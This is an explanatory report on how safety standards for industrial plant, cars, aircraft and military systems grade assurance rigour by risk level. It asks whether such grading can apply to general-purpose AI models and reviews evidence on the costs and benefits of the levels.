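# Grading assurance rigor by risk level for general-purpose AI models

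## What are integrity levels, and why is assurance graded at all?

An integrity level is a grade that engineers give to a function or component of a system according to the risk of its failure. The grade determines how demanding the safety work on it has to be. Standards for industrial plant, cars and aircraft all use such grades. In recent years, legislators and AI developers have drawn up similar schemes for artificial intelligence, with stricter duties at higher risk. To assign an engineering grade, engineers need to know what a component is for. The makers of a general-purpose AI model often do not know this, because the model can do many kinds of task and go into many different products. It is therefore an open question whether grading by risk can work for such models.

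Assurance is graded because of cost. A modern car or airliner runs a very large amount of software, and the most demanding checks, such as having people outside the development team verify the requirements and tests, take skilled staff a long time. No manufacturer could afford them for every line of code. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, explains that being sure a system will do no harm would require considering every circumstance it may meet and everything that could go wrong in it. Both lists are potentially infinite but resources are limited, so he thinks it reasonable to allocate them in proportion to risk. This principle helps divide a budget, but it doesn't determine how large the budget should be or how to find out where the risk lies.

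### Brakes, radios and the basic terms

A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm under foreseeable conditions, such as a moving car that does not slow when the driver presses the brake pedal. *Risk* combines the likelihood of a hazard with the severity of the harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticizes writers on AI for often treating the two words as interchangeable. They should be kept separate because a hazard can be rare and still carry a high risk. Brakes may fail very rarely, but the resulting crash can kill, whereas a car radio that fails every week carries almost no risk.

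A *safety function* is a function that has to work correctly to prevent or limit a hazard, such as slowing a car on demand. *Assurance* is the work and evidence that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe: reviews, analyses, tests, and their records. Even a flawless brake controller has no assurance if nobody has checked it or written anything down. *Rigor* is how demanding the required assurance is, in terms of the number of objectives the developer must meet, the strength of the methods, and the independence of the people who check. An *integrity level* sets the required rigor according to risk, so a car's brakes get a high level and its radio gets none.

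A component's level depends partly on the system it belongs to, so the verdict on the radio may not hold for another design of car. In another design, the radio might share a data network with the brakes, and a fault in the radio could flood the network and delay the braking signal. Even if the radio's software were identical, its failure would now contribute to a hazard, and the engineers would have to either give the radio a higher grade or separate it from the brakes.

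The industrial standard IEC 61508, from which several other safety standards descend, makes this dependence explicit by specifying both what each safety function has to do and how reliably it has to do it. An overview by the standard's publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), illustrates these two requirements with a particular valve on a particular pressure vessel. The first requirement, which comes from a hazard analysis, is that the valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in the vessel reaches 2.6 bar, to prevent a rupture. The second, which comes from a risk assessment, is that the function must reach safety integrity level 2 and cut the risk by a factor of 150.

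Integrity levels prescribe how developers work, instead of only setting a maximum failure rate, partly because software does not wear out as hardware does. A failure rate is useful for hardware because engineers have records of how often such parts break. Software fails because somebody specified, wrote or changed it wrongly, and the fault remains until particular conditions trigger it. Engineers call such failures systematic, and an IEC overview gives their importance as the reason for safety integrity levels. The overview also reproduces a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The study traced 44% of the primary causes to the specification, 20% to changes after commissioning and only 15% to design and implementation. The sample is small and comes from chemical plant and machinery, but it helps explain why the standards cover how people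 specify, change and check a system as well as how well the finished product performs.

### Three families of levels

Three families of integrity levels matter most here.

| Family | Standard | Field | Grades, from least to most demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety integrity level (SIL) | IEC 61508 | Electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, mainly in industry | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) | ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | ASIL A, B, C, D |
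| Development assurance level (DAL) | DO-178C | Airborne software | Level E, D, C, B, A |

The letters run in opposite directions for cars and aircraft, so D is the strictest grade for a car and the second lightest for an aircraft. The grades also mean different things. A SIL stands for an amount of risk reduction, from a factor of 10–100 at SIL 1 to a factor of 10,000–100,000 at SIL 4. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines an ASIL as specifying which of the standard's requirements and safety measures a part of the vehicle needs to avoid unreasonable risk. A vehicle function can also be classed as QM (quality management), which ISO does not count as an ASIL. An ordinary radio would normally be in this class. An aviation level reflects the worst effect that a software failure could have on the aircraft.

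The car standard adapts the industrial one, and the aviation standard has its own history. *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway's NASA study of DO-178C, reports that the first document in the series appeared in 1982, revision B introduced the five levels in December 1992, and the current revision followed in 2011. A new edition of the industrial standard's software part will soon replace the 2010 edition. *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a catalogue entry from Albania's standards body, DPS, lists the final text at the formal approval stage in June 2026.

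### What a level changes in aviation software

DO-178C shows most clearly what a level does because it states rigor as a countable list of objectives, which are things the developer has to show. One objective is that the software's high-level requirements comply with the requirements of the wider system. For each level, the standard fixes which objectives apply and which of them the developer must meet "with independence". Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that this means someone other than the person who produced an item has to verify it. In its guidance, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European regulator EASA expects an applicant who uses the standard to satisfy all the objectives for the assigned level.

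The counts below are from Rushby. The pairing of levels with failure conditions follows *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing software for certification. The examples for levels A to D come from AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, which describes the previous revision, and the example for level E comes from *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019).

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Example | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
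|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Fly-by-wire controls | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | Fuel management | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | Radio link between pilot and air traffic control | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | Flight data recorder | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | Passenger entertainment | 0 | 0 |

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the same totals for levels A to D. Holloway counts 63 objectives at level C, but the difference is too small to matter here.

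The total number of objectives understates the difference between levels A and B. Only two objectives disappear, but the number that call for an independent checker falls from 33 to 21. More than half the objectives disappear between levels C and D, a change Rushby explains by drawing on Holloway's work. At level C and above, developers write high-level requirements, break them down into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and show that each step agrees with the one before. Level D drops the low-level requirements and every objective that concerned them, so developers compare the code directly with the high-level requirements. The only remaining measure of test thoroughness is whether the tests cover every high-level requirement, and developers no longer have to show that the tests exercised every statement in the code. The six objectives for configuration management (keeping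 track of versions, changes and reported problems) still apply at level D exactly as they do at higher levels.

Holloway also sorted the objectives by what they contribute. Some bear directly on whether the software is correct, and others on how justified anyone is in believing that it is. Covering every statement with a test belongs to the second group, since a program can be correct even if its tests missed a line. By his preliminary count, 21 of the 71 objectives at level A concern correctness, 36 concern confidence and 14 set the context. At level D the figures are 8, 10 and 8. On this reading, about half of the objectives at the highest level provide reasons to trust the result, and their number drops proportionally faster than the rest as the level falls.

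Rushby takes seriously the question of how, if the claims and evidence in a level A safety case together support its conclusion, a level C case that leaves some of them out can also be sound. He considers three ways to weaken the case. The first is to delete some of its claims, which he advises against because an argument that needed those claims no longer holds without them. The second is to keep every claim but accept weaker evidence. This leaves the reasoning intact, though he thinks the weakening should be fairly even, since a case is probably about as strong as its weakest piece of evidence. The third is to rebuild the argument in a simpler form, as the step from C to D appears to do. The second and third options seem to count as grading, while the first looks more like leaving things out. Readers cannot tell from a list of objectives which of the three was intended, and DO-178C gives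 little rationale for its contents.

Holloway notes that the argument for level D software depends critically on the assumption that level D was the right level to assign. Developers cannot check this assumption by following DO-178C, because both the level and the requirements they judge the software against come from a safety assessment of the aircraft, which happens outside the standard. If that assessment overlooked a hazard, a team could meet all 26 level D objectives and still have done far too little.

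### Models and the systems built on them

In AI, the corresponding distinction is between a model and a system. A model is the trained component, which takes an input and returns an output. An AI system is a product or service built on one or more models, together with its tools, interface and safeguards. Safeguards are measures, such as filters or limits on access, that reduce the harm the model can do. The same language model can be used in an app that drafts verses for greeting cards and in a chemical plant, where it reads sensor data and sends commands to the valve on the pressure vessel. A wrong output may burst the vessel in the plant, while in the app it only spoils a card. This difference comes from the operational context, which is the equipment, users, environment and task in which the component works.

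The established method for setting a safety integrity level (SIL) carries over rather well to AI in a known context. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue that a hazard analysis treats any control system as a black box. The level depends on the consequences of faulty behaviour, whatever produces it, so the analyst can find it in the usual way, though assessing whether the AI then meets it is harder. They say that a nursing robot that gives medicine and carries patients would surely need a SIL, and so would an autonomous driving system. For speech recognition, face recognition and data processing, they say only that it depends on how the result is used. The robot is easier to place because it has a specific job, whereas speech recognition is an ability that many systems might use. A general-purpose model has a great many such abilities at once.

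Legislators and developers have nonetheless begun to grade AI, mostly by other means. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form as categories of expected harm, each specifying in advance the measures that a system in it must have. Three kinds of scheme are in use. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into legal categories, mainly by purpose, and attaches stricter duties to riskier uses. Compute thresholds apply stricter duties to models whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Capability thresholds, which developers write into their own safety policies, call for stronger safeguards once a model shows a described ability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon.

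Only the first of these starts from use, as the engineering standards do. The other two grade the model itself, which is appealing because the developer has the model before anyone has built a product on it. But IEC treats a SIL as a property of a safety function, and defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety functions "under all the stated conditions". A brake controller has stated conditions, but Khlaaf argued in 2023 that nobody had stated them for general models, and that the number of possible applications made the models' risk intractable to evaluate. It is therefore unclear what an integrity level would mean for a model that may end up in any system.

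## How is an integrity level derived from the hazards of a system?

Engineers in every industry derive an integrity level in roughly the same order. They:

1. define the system and the context in which it will work;
2. list its hazards;
3. rate each hazard;
4. decide how much risk is tolerable;
5. assign a level to the function that has to prevent or limit the hazard;
6. pass the level down to the components that perform the function;
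7. read off the methods that the level requires.

Industries differ mainly in how they rate a hazard and turn the rating into a level. IEC 61508 uses a permitted probability of failure, ISO 26262 uses three ratings that engineers in effect add together, and aviation uses the worst effect of a failure. MIL-STD-882E, the United States military's standard for system safety, combines severity and the software's degree of control in a matrix.

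### Defining the system and finding its hazards

A derivation can grade only the hazards that fall within the definition of the system, so a narrow definition can leave out a serious hazard. ISO 26262 calls the thing under analysis an item, which *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains as the system, or group of systems, that performs a function at the level of the whole vehicle. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the text of MIL-STD-882E, requires analysts to cover the hardware and software, the interfaces with people and other equipment, the intended use and the operational environment. They also consult accident records and experience with similar systems, and consider the system's whole life up to disposal.

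Automotive engineers rate each malfunction in combination with each driving situation in which it could matter, because the harm depends on both. ISO 26262 calls these combinations hazardous events. For example, brakes that come on by themselves do little harm in an empty car park but may kill someone on a busy motorway. A single malfunction can produce many hazardous events, and the worst of them determines the integrity level.

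According to its scope statement, published by ISO, the car standard covers harm from malfunctioning electronics but not their nominal performance. It therefore does not cover a camera that works as designed but cannot pick out a pedestrian at dusk. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain that a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such performance limits.

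*Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) describes two conventions that engineers in the car industry follow when they rate an item. They choose the more cautious rating when in doubt, and they rate the item as if it had no internal safety mechanisms. The second convention prevents a circular argument in which counting a monitor inside the item would lower the item's integrity level, and so reduce the rigor of the work on the monitor itself. When a manufacturer sells many variants of a vehicle, the paper bases the analysis on the variant with the greatest potential for harm.

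### Industrial plant: a permitted probability of failure

Many industrial safety functions rarely have to act. A shutdown system may sit idle for years until the pressure in a vessel rises, and each such occasion is called a *demand*. These functions are rated by their probability of failure on demand, the share of demands on which they fail to act. This probability is the reciprocal of the risk reduction factor, so SIL 1 covers probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and each further level is ten times stricter.

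Suppose a runaway reaction in a chemical plant could rupture a vessel and kill an operator. The company decides it can tolerate one such rupture in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 a year. The pressure rises dangerously once every two years on average, or 0.5 demands a year. An alarm lets the operators stop the reaction by hand, but this layer of protection fails one time in ten. The last defence is an automatic shutdown.

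The vessel ruptures only if the pressure rises, the alarm layer fails and the shutdown fails as well. Multiplying the three gives the frequency of ruptures, and rearranging gives the figure the engineers want:

permitted probability of failure on demand = tolerable frequency ÷ (demands per year × probability that the other layer fails)

= 0.00001 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.0002

The shutdown may fail on at most one demand in 5,000, which is in the SIL 3 band. Different assumptions about the same plant can give a different level.

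| Demands per year | Alarm layer | The shutdown may fail on | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fails 1 time in 10 | 1 demand in 5,000 | SIL 3 |
| 0.05 | Fails 1 time in 10 | 1 demand in 500 | SIL 2 |
| 0.005 | Fails 1 time in 10 | 1 demand in 50 | SIL 1 |
| 0.5 | None | 1 demand in 50,000 | SIL 4 |

The shutdown hardware and software are identical in all four rows. A hundredfold uncertainty about how often the plant will need the shutdown moves the result by two levels, from SIL 3 to SIL 1. Operators with decades of records might know the demand rate to within a factor of two or three, which makes the calculation useful. If nobody knows the rate to within a factor of a hundred, the resulting level means little. The tolerable frequency affects the result just as strongly. A company that accepted one rupture in 10,000 years would need only SIL 2 in the first row.

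The multiplication also assumes that the alarm and the shutdown fail independently. If both read the same pressure sensor, a failed sensor disables both, so the engineers should not take full credit for the alarm. If they give it no credit, the last row of the table applies.

Some functions, such as the speed control of a turbine, work continuously, so IEC 61508 measures their failures per hour rather than per demand. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) puts the rates at roughly one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours for SIL 1 and one in 100 million hours for SIL 4.

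The standard does not require this particular calculation. Its fifth part collects several quantitative and qualitative methods, which IEC (2026) describes as simplified illustrations, not a definitive account. The vote on the third edition of that part closes on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. The main changes IEC lists are new references and alignment with the rest of the series, so the methods will probably stay much the same.

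### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 replaces the calculation with three ratings. *Severity* is the harm people could suffer. *Exposure* is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. *Controllability* is how well the driver or others nearby could avoid the harm.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
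| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

The standard gives a table that turns each combination into a level. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) reduces the table to a sum of the class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while 6 or less gives no ASIL. Each scale also has a class 0, and an event with a 0 on any scale gets no ASIL, whatever its sum. Of the 36 combinations of the other classes, one leads to ASIL D and half lead to no ASIL.

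A fault in the power steering could pull a car to one side on ordinary roads. The crash could kill someone (severity 3), and the car is on such roads most of the time (exposure 4). If the motor is so strong that the driver cannot hold the wheel against it, controllability is 3, the total is 10 and the steering function needs ASIL D. If the designers instead fit a motor that almost anyone can overpower, controllability is 1, the total is 8 and ASIL B is enough, even if the software is the same.

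The second car keeps its lower level only while a driver can take over. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* notes that controllability generally rises to 3 once a car drives itself without constant supervision, because the person inside may be unable to take over. The weak steering motor would then need ASIL D. Lohn draws the same conclusion for several car functions. He also points out that designers can lower a level by limiting where a vehicle operates. For example, keeping automated cars in sunny, dry regions reduces exposure.

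Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where a fault in the steering software would be dangerous. Newcomers easily confuse this with how often the fault itself will occur, which engineers do not estimate because they assume the fault has occurred. The German car industry association has compiled a catalogue of driving situations with exposure classes, so that each manufacturer need not estimate them itself.

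The tolerable risk is harder to find in this method. For the chemical plant, the company wrote down 0.00001 a year, a number anyone could dispute. *Risk Management Core* (2023) observes that ISO 26262 describes risk assessment only implicitly, and merges risk reduction with integrity when it sets an ASIL. The committee that wrote the table has in effect already decided how much risk is acceptable, and an engineer who uses the table accepts that decision without seeing a figure for it.

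Developers of automated driving can still set a numerical limit on how often a car misbehaves. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing the errors of AI in driving systems, gives the example of an upper limit on the crash rate for each class of severity, which could be expressed as an average distance between crashes. The limit is then split into two factors, the probability of the dangerous situation and the probability that the car misbehaves in it. If the limit for a type of crash were one in a million trips and the situation arose on one trip in a hundred, the car could misbehave on at most one in 10,000 of those occasions.

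People disagree about how much the three ratings depend on judgement. *Severity* is fairly easy to tie to physics, since injury rises with the change of speed in a collision. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on rating vehicle hazards, compares them with a simple set of rules. The rules assign severity 3 if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved and otherwise use the difference in speed, with 30 km/h or more counting as 3. The benchmark scores ratings from 0 to 1, giving rare and common classes equal weight. The rules scored 0.44 on severity and 0.17 on the final ASIL, while the best language model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.51 and 0.26. The ASIL scores are lower partly because the ASIL combines three ratings, and an error in any of them can shift it. These scores are for software, and experienced engineers may agree with one another much better. Still, the scores suggest that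 a description of a driving scene is not enough to determine the level.

Volpe, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, reviewed the draft standard and suggested considering severity alone, according to the summary in *Systems and Software Engineering Standards for the Automotive Domain*. That would remove the two ratings most open to argument. It would also put every potentially fatal fault on one level, including faults that any driver can correct, so manufacturers would have to spend as much on those as on the uncontrollable ones. The review also raised the idea of a government role in standardizing ASILs, but cautioned that the assessment must depend on the system's context and design. An official list that gave steering one fixed level would therefore be wrong for one of the two cars above.

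The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still in force, and its revision is at an early stage. *Road vehicles*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, shows that work on the hazard analysis part began in October 2024 under a new title. A round of comments on ISO's working draft of the part on dividing integrity levels between components ended in March 2026.

### Aircraft: the worst effect of a failure

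Aviation uses a method close to the one the Volpe review proposed for cars. Safety assessors list the ways each function of the aircraft could fail. They put each failure condition into a class, from catastrophic to no effect, and the class maps directly to a development assurance level. A function whose failure could bring down the aircraft starts at level A, even if the failure would matter only during the last minutes of a landing.

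This method does not rate exposure or controllability separately, but both still matter. When choosing the class, the assessors consider what the crew could do, so a failure that merely gives the pilots more work counts as less severe than one they cannot handle. The class also determines the tolerable risk. Lohn gives approximate limits of one failure in a billion hours for level A, one in 10 million for B, one in 100,000 for C and one in 1,000 for D. The limits differ by a factor of a hundred from one level to the next, compared with a factor of ten between SILs.

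Lohn offers these figures as a rough guide for AI designers and admits that treating levels simply as tolerable failure rates does the standards a disservice. He quotes a warning in DO-178C that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error as they would that of a random hardware failure. Engineers therefore use only the level's letter for software, not the rate.

Leaving out exposure works tolerably well here because much of the context is fixed. Khlaaf points out that aviation regulators certify a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements, rather than a "generic" vehicle for all uses. The assessors know what the aircraft is, who will fly it and what each function does in flight.

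### Military systems: how much control the software has

MIL-STD-882E uses an ordinary risk matrix, in which analysts assign each hazard one of four severity categories and one of six probability levels, from frequent to eliminated. For software, the standard replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. The Department of Defense argues that programs are usually specific to one application, so there is no historical record from which to estimate how often a given function will fail.

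The degree of control has five categories:

- *Autonomous* software controls hazardous equipment, and nobody can step in to prevent an accident.
- *Semi-autonomous* software also controls it, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act. Software that displays information on which an operator must act at once belongs here too.
- *Redundant fault-tolerant* software gives commands that somebody or something else must complete, and independent backups cover each hazardous condition. A second form of the category supplies information for critical decisions, again with several backups.
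- *Influential* software gives safety-related information to an operator, who does not need to act on it to avoid an accident.
- Software with *no safety impact* does none of this.

Crossing the category with the severity gives a software criticality index from 1, the strictest, to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
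| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the required work, which the standard calls the level of rigor. At index 1, the developers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they may also skip the design analysis. At index 4 they only have to run safety-specific tests, and at index 5 none of this work is required.

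For harm of a given severity, the index depends on how much of the decision belongs to the software. For example, a burst boiler on a warship would kill people, so the severity is catastrophic. Software that opens the relief valve on its own has index 1. If an operator has to complete the command, and independent backups guard against each way the boiler could overheat, the index is 2. If the software only reports trends in the pressure, and nobody has to act on the report to prevent a burst, the index is 3.

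Adding a human operator does not always change the index, however. Suppose the software only displays the pressure, but a sailor must shut down the boiler within seconds of a warning. A wrong reading would then let the boiler burst. The standard classifies this display as semi-autonomous, and because the harm is catastrophic, it has index 1, the same as software that controls the valve by itself. An operator adds little protection when the software is their only source of information and they have no time to check it.

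This second matrix sets the minimum work needed to find out what the software contributes to the risk. The Department of Defense says it is not an assessment of the risk itself, although it looks like one. If a team skips some of the work, it must record the omission as a contribution to the risk of the whole system. A designated official must then take responsibility for the remaining risk by accepting it before anyone is exposed to it, whereas in the chemical plant the company set a tolerable frequency in advance.

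Khlaaf recommends MIL-STD-882E as a basis for assessing AI because it addresses the behaviour of whole systems, whereas methods for hardware focus on broken parts. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for people who buy military equipment, includes hazards from AI and autonomous weapons among those that the process must cover. However, *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the military standard defines few specific measures for each level of risk once a hazard has been rated, and uses ISO 26262, the car standard, to supply them.

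The current version is Change 1, dated September 2023 (Air Force, *Standard Practice System Safety*, 2023). A larger revision may follow. A review in 2024 identified 62 gaps, according to slides from a conference of NDIA, an American defence industry association. The Air Force would publish a revision F in stages if the reviewers recommended it.

### Passing the level down, and dividing it

So far the level belongs to a function, such as steering the car or shutting down the reaction. Engineers then trace which components the function relies on. In the car industry, they write a safety goal for each hazardous event that has an ASIL, such as that the steering must not pull the car out of its lane. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes how this goal inherits the level, followed by every requirement derived from it. A component that serves several functions takes the highest level among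 them, unless engineers can show that its parts do not interfere with one another.

The industrial standard uses a separate term, *systematic capability*, for how well a component's developers have guarded against design faults, provided that the buyer follows their instructions. A controller with systematic capability 3 is suitable for a SIL 3 function, but it has no SIL until somebody gives it a function. Manufacturers often fail to distinguish the two in their brochures, and IEC lists a clearer distinction between required SIL and achieved capability among the changes in the first part of the third edition.

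Meeting a high level is expensive, so engineers look for ways to divide it. ISO 26262 allows them to split an ASIL D requirement between two components that each meet ASIL B, if the two are sufficiently independent. Lohn gives this example and another in which an ASIL A component and an ASIL B component share an ASIL C requirement. If A through D are numbered 1 through 4, the components' levels add up to the original level in both examples. Engineers write the divided level as ASIL B(D) to show the original level, and they still integrate and test the combined components to ASIL D.

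The reasoning depends on multiplying failure probabilities, as it did with the alarm and the shutdown. If two components each fail on one demand in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail together on one demand in 10,000. If one in ten of each component's failures instead has a cause that makes both fail, joint failures occur on about one demand in 900, more than ten times as often. Even if only one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, joint failures are about twice as frequent as they would be if all failures were independent.

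Showing that components are independent therefore requires substantial evidence. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) explains that each component must be able to meet the safety requirement alone. Two components that each do half of the job do not qualify, since the function fails when either of them does. Engineers must also search for common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply, a shared sensor, or a mistake in the specification that both teams used. They must also rule out cascades, in which one component's failure causes the other to fail, as when a faulty radio floods the network that carries the braking signal.

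Two copies of the same program contain the same faults and will usually make the same mistake on the same input, so a second copy protects against a broken computer but not against faulty software. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of design patterns, therefore considers for each pattern whether the parts may have a lower integrity level than the whole.

### Reading off the methods

Once each component has its level, the engineers consult the standard's tables of methods. In ISO 26262, each row is a method, each column is a level, and each entry shows whether the standard highly recommends the method, recommends it, or makes no recommendation for or against it. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* uses the handling of software errors as an example. At ASIL C, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, which keeps the software's most important functions running after a fault. At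 ASIL D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, in which separate channels do the same job. Adler and Klaes add that such tables leave some freedom, because different combinations of methods can satisfy the same level.

They also describe a break in the logic for software. The shutdown in the chemical plant had a permitted failure probability of 1 in 5,000, but that number applies only to random hardware faults, and software faults are all systematic. The standards also do not define any measure of how effective a software method is. For the software, the 1 in 5,000 is used only to select a column in a table, and whether the methods in a stricter column produce fewer failures is a separate question.

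Developers would struggle to close the gap by observing the finished software, because gathering enough evidence can take too long. Braband and Schäbe report that claiming SIL 4 from experience in use requires about 300 million hours without failure. That would take one device over 34,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 identical devices more than three years. This is one reason standards grade developers' work instead of waiting for evidence from use.

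Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, point out that a table in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards, and they conclude that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical plants. Braband and Schäbe argue that the entry concerns only AI that corrects faults in a running control system, not AI that is part of the control system by design. The entry's wording favours this narrower reading, since it pairs "artificial intelligence" with "fault correction". Even so, the tables offer little guidance on how to develop a learned component at any level.

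### The five inputs

These derivations all use five inputs: a hazard, its severity, the exposure to it, the ability of people or other equipment to avoid or control it, and a tolerable risk. The standards differ in how they treat these inputs.

| Input | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | Aviation | MIL-STD-882E, for software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Event that the function must prevent | Malfunction in a driving situation | Failure condition of an aircraft function | Accident to which the software could contribute |
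| Severity | Reflected in the tolerable frequency | Classes S0 to S3 | Class of failure condition | Four categories |
| Exposure | Demands per year | Classes E0 to E4 | Taken for granted, with rates per hour | Rated for the hazard as a whole, absent from the software matrix |
| Avoidance or control | Other layers of protection | Classes C0 to C3 | Crew's ability to cope, as part of the class | Control category |
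| Tolerable risk | A stated frequency | Built into the table | A rate for each class | Accepted by a designated official |

Only one of the five, the tolerable risk, could be set in advance for every product, for instance by a law capping the frequency of fatal accidents. To determine the other four, analysts need to know what the component is connected to, what people use it for, and who or what could step in when it fails.

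## Does grading save money, and do higher levels make software safer?

Grading by risk is worthwhile only if lower levels are cheaper and higher levels make software safer. Anyone who applies the method to AI makes both assumptions. Engineers have published little evidence for either, and much of it comes from aviation.

### What each level costs

Independent measurements of the cost of each level are hard to find. The clearest figure comes from Synopsys, which sells a tool for checking source code. It puts the typical cost of certifying software under DO-178 at $25 to $100 per line, and says auditors' scrutiny of the most critical code can double it. Synopsys offers its tool as a way to reduce this cost, so it has an incentive to quote a high figure. A study for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes the cost of compliance as "generally high".

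Suppose ordinary code costs $50 a line, the most critical code costs $100, and a project has a million lines. Treating every line as critical would cost $100 million. Grading reduces the bill to $55 million if a tenth of the code is critical, but only to $95 million if nine tenths is, which is hardly worth the effort. The saving depends on the difference in price and on how much code engineers can safely assign to a lower level.

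In the journal CrossTalk (2003), Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ gives figures for one kind of check, an independent team's analysis of code after development. In his experience, about 10% of a military aircraft's software, or roughly 500,000 lines, is safety-critical. Analysing that code costs less than $13 million on average, under 0.4% of the cost of developing the aircraft. At the same rate, analysing all five million lines would cost up to $130 million. That is still under 4% of the development cost, so a manufacturer might be able to afford this check for all the code, without grading.

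The most rigorous technique German describes is mathematically proving that code matches its specification. It is much slower, at about five lines per analyst per day. At 220 working days a year, proving the critical tenth of the aircraft's code would take about 450 person-years, and proving all of it would take about 4,500. Grading therefore saves the most when the method is slowest.

None of these figures shows which step between levels adds the most cost, but judging from the tasks each level requires, it is probably the step between C and D. The number of objectives drops most there. Timothy Budden of the software company Avista lists the documents required at each level in the same issue of CrossTalk. According to his list, level D does not require the written standards for requirements, design and code that levels A to C require, and its planning documents can be less detailed.

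Only Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, which is expensive. Testers have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program opens a valve when the pressure is high and the pump is off, they need tests in which changing only the pressure changes the outcome and tests in which changing only the pump's state does. A paper in *SPARK*, Praxis Critical Systems' brochure for a programming language, attributes much of the cost to repeating such tests after every correction.

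SPARK is a restricted version of the language Ada, designed so that tools can check programs before anyone runs them. According to Praxis, Lockheed used it on the C-130J transport aircraft and developed the software for half the typical cost of code that is not safety-critical. This result probably isn't typical, so it is weak evidence that a high level need not cost more. The claim comes from a seller and its customer, and the paper describes the program's many functions as independent of one another and simple to specify.

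### The C-130J comparison

The best-known comparison between levels also comes from the C-130J. *Use of Static Code Analysis to Support the Safety Certification* (Granville and Harrison, 1998) describes how Britain's Ministry of Defence had outside companies examine the aircraft's safety-critical software before it took delivery. The companies used static analysis, which examines code without running it. Analysts look for code that can never run, variables that a program reads before setting them, and differences between what the code does and what its specification requires.

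The results reached a wider audience through *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001) and then German's article in CrossTalk. The programs he covers ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and included flight control, engine control and anti-skid brakes. German reports no discernible difference between level A and level B code. He concludes that even the most extensive testing leaves errors that static analysis can find.

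German gives no anomaly rate for either level. His published numbers compare programming languages instead.

| Language | Worst program | Average | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26–167 | 12.5 |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 |
| SPARK | – | 4 | – |

*Anomalies per thousand lines of code. A tool generated the code of the best C and Ada programs automatically.*

About 1% of the anomalies had implications for safety. At the average rate for Ada, a program of 20,000 lines would contain 500 anomalies, about five of them relevant to safety. If a program built to a higher level had three, nobody could tell whether the level or chance explained the difference. To detect a difference in dangerous errors between two levels, researchers would need many programs at each level, preferably in the same language and from developers of similar skill.

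Dewi Daniels, who led one of the analysis teams, raises a more basic objection. In *Thorough Test Suite?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Daniels (2019) writes that most of the code had not yet been through DO-178B verification when his colleagues examined it. The analysts also counted everything from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. Daniels himself analysed the C program with 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its supplier had never developed safety-critical software before and had hired a single contractor to write it. The certification representative rejected the program, and another vendor supplied a replacement.

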